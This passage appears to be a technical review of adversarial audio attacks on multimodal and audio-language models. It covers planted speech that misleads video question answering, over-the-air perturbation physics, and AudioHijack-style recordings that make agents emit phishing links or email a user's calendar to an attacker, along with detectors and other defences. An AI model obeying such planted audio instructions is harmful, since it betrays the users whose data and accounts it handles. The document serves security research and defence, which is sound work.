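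This preference gives some protection against an attacker who adds a false dog bark to a video of a cat, but it doesn't mean the system checks whether sound and picture match. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a version of VideoLLaMA2 whether they matched, and its yes-or-no answers were close to chance. The main target of the audio-only experiments could therefore hardly notice a mismatch, which makes its collapse less surprising and less informative about models that can.

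### When the false sound is speech

Plain speech produces a different pattern from false sound effects. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed a synthetic voice into the soundtracks of videos and left the pictures unchanged. The voice named a particular wrong answer, and a trial counted as a success only if the model gave that answer. The attack did not use access to the models' internals.

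On MMA-Bench, a benchmark that asks what object a video shows or sounds like, the newer commercial models mostly resisted the attack. When the question was about the picture, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer 0.76% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.15%, compared with 24.27% for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A clean picture evidently protects a strong model when the question is about something clearly visible.

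The protection failed on WorldSense, which has harder multiple-choice questions that draw on both sound and picture. With the added voice, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the attacker's option 43.41% of the time, up from 9.53%, and its accuracy fell from 69.27% to 37.22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the attacker's option 32.18% of the time, up from 10.03%. The voice stated one of the options as the answer, so the attacker had to know the question and its options in advance, which a stranger who plants speech in a video seldom does. Chen and Ghadiyaram list attacks that don't depend on the question as future work.

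In controls that fill a gap in the perturbation experiments, random noise and unrelated speech barely changed the answers of the two models tested. A voice that named only the letter of a wrong option raised the attack success rate from roughly 15% with noise or unrelated speech to 23.16% on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 33.47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The effect came from the meaning of the words, and PandaGPT, an older model that barely understands speech, was almost immune.

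### Changing several inputs at once

An attacker may gain more by changing the picture or text as well as the sound. Hussain and colleagues cite three studies as examples of attacks that need control of several inputs, but only the one by Tian and Xu changes both sound and picture. When Tian and Xu attacked both, accuracy on the instrument videos fell to 15.38% under the simplest method and to zero under the two stronger ones.

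Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, describe a "tri-modal" attack on models that judge whether short videos are appropriate. The attack leaves the videos unchanged and consists of three misleading passages of text, one each about what the video shows, its sound and its overall meaning. The models received five still frames, a transcript and a written description of the sound, so they never processed any audio. With all three passages, ten models gave the wrong verdict on 77% to 95% of 1,009 videos. With only the passage about sound, they were wrong on 21% to 89%. The paper doesn't report how often the models were wrong without an attack, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the text caused.

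Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, changed images and text but not sound. They planted an instruction in a document or web page that an agent would read, altered the user's image so that the model's vision system would register it as a picture of the planted task, and added computed text to the user's command. With the instruction planted in a document, the attack succeeded on one task in 84% to 97% of trials. The range fell to 67% to 78% without the altered image and 50% to 81% without the added text. In a test with a small robot car, a malicious command alone made the car ignore a stop sign in 4 of 10 runs, and the full attack did so in 9 of 10. Each input contributed, but an attacker who can edit the user's command already has most of the control over the agent that an attacker wants.

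Chen and Ghadiyaram offer the fairest comparison because they delivered the same false claim in different ways. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on MMA-Bench or chose the attacker's task in a simulated robot experiment.

| Target | False speech | False on-screen text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, questions about the picture | 24.27% | 50.34% | 83.13% |
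| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, questions about the sound | 34.93% | 46.17% | 83.43% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, questions about the picture | 0.76% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, questions about the sound | 6.69% | 12.21% | 17.71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, choosing a robot's task | 25% | not tested | 70% |

On-screen text beat speech in all twelve of their comparisons, across four models. This seems to conflict with the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which calls audio processing "a comparatively weak link". But the survey relies mainly on jailbreaks, which depend on whether safety training covers speech as well as it covers text. Sound appears to be one of the weaker ways to plant a false fact, and an attacker who can add matching text usually should.

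### The argument from coordination

The case for audio-only attacks answers that attackers usually can't. Coordinating several inputs, the argument goes, is difficult and easy to detect. Some invented numbers show when the first half holds. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting false sound into a system and a 0.05 chance of altering its video. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, a twentieth of the chance for sound alone. In general,

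$$P(\text{sound and video}) = P(\text{sound}) \times P(\text{video, given sound})$$

Independence is a poor assumption in the most common case, because whoever uploads a video controls both its soundtrack and its pictures. The last factor is then 1, and the chance of controlling both is 0.2, the same as the chance of controlling the sound.

Multiplying these invented chances of access by the robot experiment's success rates gives a purely illustrative comparison. An attack through sound alone has a 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 chance of success. An attack through sound and text together has a 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 chance if access to each is independent, and a 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 chance if one person controls both. Sound alone is therefore more likely to succeed than the combined attack when access is independent, but less likely when one person controls both.

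The second half of the argument, that coordinated changes are easy to detect, is weaker. A false sound on its own may contradict the picture, which a detector can check for, but an attacker who changes both can make them agree.

In some ordinary situations, attackers control only the sound. A person can speak, or leave a radio on, near a robot or phone whose camera points elsewhere. A stranger's holiday video can also pick up sound from the radio. Someone who joins a video meeting by telephone contributes a voice but no picture, and even a participant with a camera can't change the others' slides.

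Reused music is perhaps the most interesting case, because a musician or a seller of sound effects can publish a track that thousands of people put under their own videos. The musician knows the track in advance, and so knows more about the recording than Hussain and colleagues assumed. But the musician can't predict the pictures or voice that people will add. In these situations a clean picture will be present, and how much it protects the system depends on how the system uses it.

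### Checking the sound against the picture

Hussain and colleagues suggest that defenders compare the inputs and look for disagreement, although they did not test this. Ma and colleagues had built such a detector for systems that recognise speech from a voice and moving lips. It uses a separate network that measures how well a stretch of sound fits the mouth in five video frames. The network compares the frames with the sound at many time offsets, up to a second either way. In a genuine recording, one offset fits much better than the rest, so the detector takes the gap between the typical and the best mismatch as its score:

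$$\text{confidence} = \operatorname{median}(d) - \min(d)$$

where *d* is the set of mismatches. A perturbation disturbs the features that the network relies on, and the gap shrinks.

The team measured detection as the chance that a randomly chosen attacked clip looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Theirs scored between 0.74 and 0.99, and did best on the crudest attacks. Against a stronger method that cut the recogniser's accuracy to nearly zero, it scored between 0.77 and 0.90. At 0.77, the clean clip looks more suspicious in nearly a quarter of pairs, which would mean many false alarms in daily use. The attacks changed both sound and video, so the scores don't measure how well the detector handles false sound alone, and none of the attacks were designed to fool the detector as well as the recogniser.

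A more recent detector checks for replaced speech by testing whether the words fit the speaker's lips. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) reports 95.8% accuracy, falling to 82.8% on fakes from a video generator absent from the training data. The researchers have not yet tested the detector on noisy sound or compressed video, and most online video is compressed.

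Both detectors need a visible mouth, so they don't cover most situations in which an attacker controls only the sound. A check that flagged every sound without a visible source would reject a lot of harmless material, because narration, background music and off-camera voices are normal in video.

Building the comparison into the model itself has had mixed results. Tian and Xu trained their network to give matching sound and picture similar features, but this raised accuracy under the simplest sound-only attack only from 51.92% to 52.88%. Training the two sets of features to be different raised it to 70.19%, and also replacing suspect features with combinations of stored clean ones raised it to 73.08%. A network without any sound input would still have done better. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) is more encouraging. Its method of combining inputs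 uses their consistency to resist an attack on any one of them, without losing accuracy on clean data. It was tested on recognising actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment, which are narrower tasks than answering open questions about a video.

An easier defence is to rely on a large model to notice the conflict by itself, which sometimes works. When Mustakim and colleagues denied that an object was in a video, models often replied that the claim did not match what they were seeing or hearing. The team got round this by keeping the facts and changing only how they were interpreted, for instance by presenting laughter as mockery. Models can also fail to compare the inputs. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) gives an example in which a skateboarder crashes onto concrete and a model may report a heavy thud that isn't on the soundtrack. Chen and Ghadiyaram tried reminding Qwen2.5-Omni-7B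 to ignore instructions embedded in the video, which lowered the attacker's success rate on WorldSense from 60.6% to 58.8%. Further training on attacked videos lowered it to 52.0%.

Checking whether the inputs agree is also of limited use when the false sound is a command. In the robot experiment, the model received two camera views, the owner's spoken instruction and a second voice that asked for a different task. Both tasks were possible in the scene, so the pictures contradicted neither voice. To choose between them, the model would need evidence about who is speaking and whether that person may give orders, which a view of the kitchen drawers doesn't provide.

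## Whether the attack survives a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone

Hussain and colleagues attacked VideoLLaMA2 by supplying altered soundtracks as files, so the model received every sample exactly as they had computed it. An attacker who plays the sound through a loudspeaker doesn't have that control, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound before it reaches the model. Ordinary speech survives these changes. If computed perturbations don't, they threaten only people who give a model the attacker's file, not everyone within earshot.

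### What happens to the sound on the way

A room impulse response records how a single click reaches the microphone: first the direct sound, then a trail of weaker copies reflected from the walls, ceiling and furniture. Any longer sound amounts to a row of clicks of different sizes, one for each sample, and each click sets off the same trail. Adding up the overlapping trails is an operation called convolution, written with an asterisk:

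$$y[n] = \sum_k h[k]\,p[n-k] + w[n], \qquad\text{or in short}\qquad y = h * p + w$$

Here *p* is the played sound, *h* the room impulse response, *w* the background noise and *y* the sound the microphone receives.

Even one echo can upset the balance of frequencies in a carefully designed sound. Suppose an echo travels 34 cm further than the direct sound, arrives one millisecond later and is half as strong. A 500 Hz tone completes half a cycle in that time, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and halves its amplitude. A 1,000 Hz tone completes a full cycle, so the echo raises its amplitude by half. If the two tones left the loudspeaker equally strong, the second now has three times the amplitude of the first. Real rooms add thousands of echoes, and moving the microphone changes them all.

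If the user is speaking, their voice *x* and the perturbation *δ* also reach the microphone by different paths:

$$y = h_{\text{user}} * x + h_{\text{attacker}} * \delta + w$$

Sound travels about 2 cm between two samples at 16 kHz. A perturbation that must line up exactly with particular words will therefore fail if the phone moves a few centimetres, even if the attacker managed to predict the words.

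The equipment also distorts the sound. Small loudspeakers reproduce low notes poorly, and microphones differ in which pitches they pick up best. Playing the sound louder helps only up to a point. In the over-the-air tests in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019), the loudest signals exceeded the microphone's range, which cut off their peaks and made the attack less accurate.

Many devices then suppress noise before passing the sound on, which may also remove a perturbation that resembles noise. Experiments don't always include this step. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) reports recordings made in demanding locations, including a busy Hollywood street on a Friday evening, but with all configurable on-device audio processing switched off.

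### How quickly the level falls

In open space, sound spreads over an ever larger area, and its level falls by 6 dB each time the distance doubles:

$$L(d) = L(d_0) - 20\log_{10}\frac{d}{d_0}$$

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) measured average background noise of 42.0 dB in an office and 59.8 dB in a studio apartment with a loud air conditioner. The table compares these levels with a hypothetical loudspeaker that produces 75 dB at 20 cm.

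| Distance | Level of the attack | Compared with the office noise | Compared with the apartment noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 75 dB | 33 dB above | 15 dB above |
| 1 m | 61 dB | 19 dB above | 1 dB above |
| 2 m | 55 dB | 13 dB above | 5 dB below |
| 4 m | 49 dB | 7 dB above | 11 dB below |

The user's voice is usually a bigger obstacle than the background noise. Conversational speech measures about 60 dB at one metre, so someone holding a phone 30 cm from their mouth produces roughly 70 dB at the microphone. The loudspeaker in the example, two metres away, would be 15 dB weaker at the microphone than the user's voice. Indoors, the total sound level falls more slowly with distance than the formula predicts because echoes add energy, but the echoes arrive late and smeared, which makes them less useful to the attacker.

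### Computing one sound for many rooms

An attacker who can't measure the victim's room can prepare for many possible rooms. The standard method, expectation over transformation, minimises the average loss over a collection *T* of random distortions:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L\big(f(t(\delta)),\, y_{\text{chosen}}\big) \;\approx\; \min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(h_i * \delta + w_i),\, y_{\text{chosen}}\big)$$

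At each step, software applies several distortions to the current sound, calculates how to change each distorted version to bring the model closer to the chosen output, and averages the results. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* describes an attack that used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, all variations on a template. The GhostPrefix attack used 271 room responses measured in real places and also simulated delays, noise and differences between devices.

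A simplified calculation shows why a sound that works in many rooms tends to be louder. Suppose each room has one best direction in which to change the samples, and the best directions for any two rooms have a cosine similarity of *ρ*. An attacker who knows the room can put the whole perturbation into its best direction. An attacker preparing for many rooms has to use the average direction, and a perturbation of the same size then has only √*ρ* times the effect in each room. Restoring the full effect requires

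$$\text{extra level} = 20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}} = -10\log_{10}\rho \ \text{ dB}$$

The extra level is 3 dB if *ρ* is 0.5 and 10 dB if *ρ* is 0.1. Real models don't respond this simply, but the calculation fits the observation that attacks designed to work through the air are typically audible.

The method also protects only against the kinds of distortion the attacker simulated. The GhostPrefix attack was trained on steady noise and still worked well with it, but brief clicks and claps noticeably lowered its success rate.

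### From mangled speech to unseen rooms

The first hidden commands were distorted speech. *Cocaine Noodles* describes how to process a spoken command so that it keeps enough acoustic detail for a recogniser but is hard for people to understand. *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) developed the idea further, and *CommanderSong* (2018) put commands into songs. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) observed that such attacks often worked only with specific microphones and loudspeakers. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) attacked commercial voice assistants using a substitute model.

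*Imperio* (2019) judged that the early over-the-air demonstrations, including the one from 2016, were either tailored to a single fixed room or, like *CommanderSong*, hard to reproduce elsewhere with a proven success rate. Its own attack, on the Kaldi recogniser, was meant to work without measurements of the target room. The researchers tested it in a lecture room of about 77 square metres, a meeting room of 38 and an office of 31, with and without a clear line between loudspeaker and microphone. The lecture room had the longest-lasting echoes but, to their surprise, gave the best results, so strong echoes evidently don't defeat an attack if the attacker has prepared for them.

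### From a laptop speaker to a phone

Sadasivan and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model. They first supplied a file of noise, with no accompanying speech or text, computed to make the model output one of three phrases: the assistant's wake phrase alone, or the wake phrase followed by a request to delete calendar events or to send money. The noise lasted two or four seconds, and they capped its amplitude at 1% or 10% of full scale. In all 12 combinations of phrase, duration and amplitude cap, the model produced the exact phrase in ten out of ten runs.

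An attack counted as a success if the model wrote the phrase, and the model wasn't connected to a calendar or bank account. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can control the model's output, but it didn't test whether an attacker can make an assistant act.

For the over-the-air test, the researchers played four-second sounds on an HP Chromebook's built-in speaker, recorded them with an iPhone 15 and gave the recordings to the model. All the sounds used the 10% cap. Success depended on which distortions the researchers had simulated while computing each sound.

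| Simulated distortions | Success through the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands during the computation was the decisive step. This spreads the effective pattern across many frequencies, so the sound still works when a loudspeaker or an echo weakens some of them. None of the three distortions imitates a room's echoes, but together they were enough for the attack to work in this test.

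It is unclear how widely the 100% result applies, because the paper doesn't give the distance between the devices, the size of the room, the background noise or the playback volume. The ten runs behind each percentage differed in the random seed the model used to generate text, so they don't represent ten rooms or ten positions. The amplitude cap is also little guide to how loud the sound was, because it applies to the file and the attacker can turn up the volume. The result shows that a computed sound can still work when played and recorded on cheap consumer equipment, but not that someone could attack phones across a café.

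An instruction telling the model to ignore background noise didn't help. The attack still produced the wake phrase every time. Processing the recording was more effective, as tests with the wake-phrase attack show:

| Processing applied before the model | Computed file | Recording made through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20%, up or down | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
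| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Neural compression at the highest quality tested | 50% | 0% |

Playing the attack over the air evidently left it with little tolerance for further distortion, since the recording failed under changes that the original file survived. Noise suppression in a real phone could therefore determine whether the attack works, although an attacker who knew about it could include it among the simulated distortions.

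Files that attackers haven't prepared for distortion can keep some of their effect too. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), jailbreak sounds still worked in 13.0% to 43.5% of trials on three audio-language models after resampling to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz. The paper leaves playback through the air to future work.

### Computed noise against random noise

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to spoil a user's request by adding computed noise to speech. Any noise makes recognition harder, so they compared it with random noise of similar amplitude. They used two measures. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words and divides the total by the number of words in the reference, in this case the model's transcript of the clean recording. The other measure, perplexity, reflects how uncertain the model was about its own output:

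$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

where *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 10 means the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The last column of the table shows how often the perplexity exceeded the 99th percentile for clean recordings. The results come from 2,000 four-second clips supplied as files.

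| Added noise | Word error rate | Unusually uncertain outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1% of full scale | 21% | 5.65% |
| Computed, 1% of full scale | 28% | 15.45% |
| Random, 10% of full scale | 21% | 17.15% |
| Computed, 10% of full scale | 55% | 62.75% |

The quieter computed noise caused only slightly more word errors than random noise. Random noise produced a 21% word error rate at both strengths, and some of those errors may come from changes in how the model phrased its reply, such as adding a few words before the transcript. The louder computed noise had a clear effect of its own, more than doubling the word error rate.

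The over-the-air version used 25 recorded sentences, each run four times. Average perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 2.99 with random noise and 14.08 with computed noise. The standard deviation for computed noise was 17.36, larger than the average, so the damage varied widely between outputs. In one example from Sadasivan and colleagues, the model turned "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" into "Peter, look at the front of this dino".

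Uncertainty is only an indirect measure of harm, since a model can be unsure and still transcribe a sentence correctly. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) measured word errors after playing 100 utterances, altered to confuse a speech recogniser, through a loudspeaker to smartphones in the same room. The word error rate after playback was 7.45% for unaltered speech and 78.23% for the altered versions, so playback alone accounts for few of the errors. But the phones faced the loudspeaker, and the attacker supplied the speech itself, which is easier than disrupting the words of a person talking nearby.

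### Sounds that wait for a pause

An attacker can avoid competing with the user's voice by playing the sound before or after it. *AudioJailbreak* plays a sound after the user's request and computes that sound using random examples of how rooms alter audio. Through the air, its jailbreaks succeeded in 88% of trials when the attacker controlled the whole prompt, and in 70% when the attacker could only add sound after someone else's words.

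GhostPrefix is a sound of about one second, played as speech begins or during a natural pause. The same sound works whatever the user says next. In one version, the recogniser adds a phrase chosen by the attacker to the start of the transcript, then transcribes the user normally. In the other, the chosen text replaces the whole transcript. The attacker needs full access to the recogniser to compute the sound, but not to play it.

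Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested GhostPrefix on up to three open recognisers in each place. Ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results among those recognisers.

| Place | Average noise | Phrase added | Transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42.0 dB | 91–95% | 90–96.7% |
| Apartment | 59.8 dB | 84–92% | 85–91.7% |
| Parked car, engine off | 45.5 dB | 97–100% | 96.7% |
| Parked car, engine running | 49.8 dB | 96.7–100% | 93.3% |
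| Moving car | 66.5 dB | 76.7–83.3% | 73.3% |

These results weaken the sceptics' claim that attacks that work with a file fail in a room. The attacker also didn't have to recompute the sound for every target. None of the 271 room responses came from the test locations, and GhostPrefix also worked on the live speech of five volunteers whose voices weren't used in the computation.

But the indoor distances were very short. The loudspeaker was 20 cm from the laptop in the tests that added a phrase and 10 cm away in those that replaced the transcript. If sound spread as it does in open space, an attacker two metres away would need 20 to 26 dB more, or 10 to 20 times the amplitude, to deliver the same level. The car tests are more convincing because the loudspeaker was near the driver's seat and the laptop was on the passenger seat. However, they used only one speech recording, and each success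 rate comes from 30 trials.

### Talking over the user

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the attacker's sound overlaps with the user's voice. They disguised spoken commands, for instance by speeding them up or translating them into another language, without tailoring the sound to a particular model. They first tested 11 models by digitally mixing the commands with the user's speech. Commands in a foreign language succeeded in 72% of trials on average, but whispered ones in only 6%.

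In the physical tests that followed, success generally fell with distance, and inaudible attacks were affected more than audible speech. Foreign-language commands held up comparatively well, including at two to five metres. The paper records those tests only as a success or failure for each model and distance, so they don't provide a success rate, but the distances are well beyond GhostPrefix's 10 to 20 cm indoors. This fits the view that plainly audible sound is the more practical danger, at least for an attacker across a room.

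### Simulating rooms in bulk

Moving loudspeakers around by hand is slow, and even a careful study covers only a few rooms. For this reason, *AS2T* (2022), which attacked systems that identify people by voice, used simulation. It combined 325 room responses measured in real places with 2,000 generated by software using the image source method, which treats each reflection as sound from a mirror-image loudspeaker behind the wall.

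If a loudspeaker and a microphone are 2 m apart and both are 1 m from the same wall, the loudspeaker's mirror image is 2 m to the side of the real one. Sound from the image travels √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 m to the microphone. This reflection arrives 2.4 milliseconds after the direct sound, with 2/2.83 ≈ 71% of its amplitude, less whatever the wall absorbs. Repeating the calculation for every wall, and for reflections of reflections, gives the full impulse response.

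An attack that works in simulation can fail in a real room. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that its attacks performed dramatically worse in a real office than in simulation. Most never produced the exact target phrase. The best version succeeded in 8.40% of attempts, after the researchers had narrowed the simulated echoes to a range that probably matched the office. They suspected that the loudspeaker and microphone, which differ from device to device, had caused some of the failures. Hussain and colleagues report that their perturbations remain effective under simulated room responses, but these too could fail in a real room.

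In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) combined real-world tests with a simulation of more than 8 million attack trials. They argue that because testing at scale is difficult, researchers had left out how the positions of people and equipment affect the sound and how easily someone could detect it, both of which matter in practice. Taking acoustics into account raised word error rates on Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 20% into 38.9%. Earlier tests that ignored the room may therefore have underestimated how much an attacker can disrupt recognition. However, word error rates measure disruption, not the ability to insert a chosen command.

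Their other proposal is a "Dual-Form Signal to Noise Ratio", which separates how stealthy the sound is at its source from how well it works on the victim's device. A single ratio calculated from the file can't capture both. If a loudspeaker is 50 cm from a phone and 4 m from the nearest person, the sound is 18 dB weaker at the person's ears than at the phone, ignoring echoes. If those distances are swapped, it is 18 dB stronger at the person's ears. The file and its SNR are the same in both cases, but in the second the attacker has to expose the person to a much louder sound to get the same level into the phone.

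## Attacks hidden in videos, music, recordings and calls

When a user uploads a video to an assistant, the model receives the soundtrack as a file, so room acoustics don't distort a perturbation hidden in it. The attacker relies on the user to upload the video for a summary or transcript.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2023 that even a chatbot with no internet connection is open to attack, because its user brings in files from outside, such as an email attachment or a WhatsApp voice message. In their audio demonstrations, one recording made PandaGPT output a phishing message when the user asked it to describe the sound. Another planted an instruction to mention Italy in later replies. These were single examples on a fairly simple model, and the paper gives no success rates. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, by Hou, He and colleagues, later compared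 five models in four scenarios involving malicious audio and found large differences between them.

### Which routes avoid the room

The same recording can reach a model in different ways, and some are much kinder to a perturbation than others.

| Case | Who delivers the sound | What may change it on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A user uploads a clip for a summary | The user | Compression and resampling by the platform |
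| An AI note-taker listens to an online meeting | A participant | Noise suppression, compression, other voices |
| An agent fetches media itself | The agent | Compression and resampling by the platform |
| A company's voice agent answers a call | The caller | Compression by the phone or internet service |
| A video plays near a smart speaker | Whoever plays it | All the platform's changes, then a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone |

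In a meeting, the attacker can send a recording into the call without playing it aloud. If they do play it aloud, the sound travels through their own room, which they can choose and test beforehand. Other participants may talk over the recording, which is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues give OpenClaw as an example of an agent that fetches media itself. People run it on their own computers and connect it to WhatsApp or Slack.

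The last case has every difficulty of an over-the-air attack, but press coverage has tended not to distinguish it clearly from attacks that give a model the audio file directly. Christian's article for Futurism, for instance, opens with a YouTube video or podcast playing in the background and taking over a smart speaker or phone. The article is about the work of Chen and colleagues, who gave audio files to models on their own computers and sent files to commercial models through programming interfaces. They didn't test audio playing in the background.

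### Making one clip work for any question

Chen and colleagues published their method, AudioHijack, at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The attacker has white-box access to a model and can alter a recording, but can't see or change what the user types or says. The altered recording therefore has to work whether the user asks for a transcript, the speaker's language or something the attacker didn't anticipate.

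The first part of the solution is to compute the sound against many sample instructions at once:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(\hat{x}, c_i),\, y_{\text{chosen}}\big)$$

Here *x̂* is the altered recording, *c*ᵢ is one of *m* sample instructions and *y* is the reply the attacker wants. As with averaging over many rooms, this favours changes that work for most of the instructions a user might give.

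The second part concerns attention. The shares of attention at each step add up to 1, so the recording competes with the user's instruction. In failed attacks, Chen and colleagues found that attention had shifted towards the instruction. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$\max(\kappa - W,\, 0)$$

where *W* is the average share of attention on the altered audio while the model writes the chosen reply, and *κ* is a minimum share set by the attacker. The penalty is zero once the audio gets at least that share. Below it, the computation has a direct incentive to make the audio more prominent.

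On the open model Voxtral-Mini, sounds computed for a single context produced the intended behaviour with only 18% to 65% of unseen instructions, depending on the behaviour. Sounds computed for many instructions did so with more than 77% for every behaviour. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success of single-context attacks but only 1 to 14 points to the others. The attacks therefore seem to generalise mostly because they are computed for varied instructions. An attacker doesn't need many sample instructions, since success stayed above 64% with 20 instead of 100.

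### What happened on 13 models

The team tried to make the model misbehave in six ways: say that it couldn't hear the audio, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a strange persona or misuse a software tool. For each chosen reply, they altered a 15-second recording using 100 instructions and tested it on 100 others. They ran 13,000 trials of the five kinds that didn't involve tools, and three language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour. A tool attack succeeded only if the model made a working call with the right details.

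Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, which is strong evidence that an attacker who knows the model doesn't need to know the user's question. The behaviours differ greatly in how much harm they could do, from a reply that the audio is empty, which is a nuisance, to tool misuse, which is more serious. The team tested tool misuse on three models that could search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email.

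The hardest tool attack asked a model to read the user's calendar and then email the contents to the attacker. It worked in 95% of trials on Ultravox but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini. The Voxtral-Mini figure is a product of three rates:

$$0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.59$$

The model made the required calls in 63% of trials, 97% of those had valid syntax, and 96% of the valid ones ran with the right details. Most failures therefore came at the first step, mainly because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

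SpeechGPT was the only model on which the attack mostly failed. It rounds sound to a codebook of only 1,000 symbols, and it showed the attacker's intended behaviour in 15% to 42% of trials. Rounding sound to a codebook isn't much protection in itself, however, because the attack worked well on two other models that use codebooks of more than 16,300 symbols.

Some of the altered files also worked on commercial voice agents related to the open models. Microsoft, which offers one of these agents, responded that the study tested direct interactions with the model, whereas applications can add more protections. This describes the experiments fairly, and Chen and colleagues list tests on complete platforms and real devices as future work.

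### Longer recordings weaken the attack

Because most podcasts and meetings last longer than 15 seconds, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on recordings of one to ten minutes, altering a 15-second segment in each. They tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, say that it couldn't hear the audio.

| Length of recording | Chosen text appeared | Intended behaviour followed |
|---|---|---|
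| 1 minute | 100% | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 95% | 76% |
| 7 minutes | 82% | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 78% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 66% | 58% |

Competition for attention would explain the decline. In a simplified model, each second of audio has a score, and its share of attention is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the altered segment lasts *n* seconds, the rest lasts *r* seconds, and the segment's score is higher by *a*, then

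$$\text{share of the altered segment} = \frac{n\,e^{a}}{n\,e^{a} + r}$$

Fifteen altered seconds compete with 45 unaltered seconds in a one-minute recording and with 585, or 13 times as many, in a ten-minute recording. To keep the same share, the attacker has to raise *a* by ln 13, or about 2.6. The attacker can instead alter more of the recording. Doubling the altered segment to 30 seconds brought the success rate on ten-minute recordings back up to 89%.

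An attacker who publishes a whole podcast can alter as much of it as they like, so length is mainly a problem of computing power. The experiment stopped at ten minutes because the two graphics processors were running out of memory. An attacker who contributes only a short jingle to someone else's podcast has a harder task, because they can't lengthen their segment. But a system that cut the podcast into short pieces before analysing it would help this attacker by removing much of the competing audio. The experiment used one of the easiest behaviours, so it doesn't show how well a phishing link or an email command would work in a long recording.

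A modest success rate can still matter when one file reaches many people. Suppose a video has a million views, one viewer in a thousand gives it to an assistant, and one in twenty of those assistants uses the model the attacker prepared for. That makes 50 people, and at a 58% success rate the attack would work on 29 of them. The attacker couldn't choose which 29, so the method suits indiscriminate fraud better than an attack on a particular person.

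### What compression does to a perturbation

Chen and colleagues don't report success rates after lossy compression, which shrinks files by discarding detail, so it is unclear whether their results would hold for a video on a public platform. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) points out that messaging apps re-encode voice messages in the Opus format, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3.

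A platform may also resample the audio. If the model takes 16 kHz audio anyway, converting from 48 kHz to 16 kHz barely hinders a well-prepared attacker. Traditional telephone audio is a bigger obstacle because it is sampled at 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz.

Lossy compression software splits the sound into short stretches, measures the strength of each frequency and rounds the values, more coarsely where the ear is unlikely to notice. If it rounds a value to the nearest multiple of 4 and the perturbation adds 0.5, the result depends on the original value. An original value of 10.5 becomes 12 with or without the perturbation, so the perturbation disappears. An original value of 9.8 rounds to 8, but 10.3 rounds to 12, so the change of 0.5 becomes a change of 4. With values spread evenly, about one in eight would jump like this. The attacker's fine pattern turns into a few coarse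 jumps, and it disappears completely where the software rounds faint high frequencies to zero.

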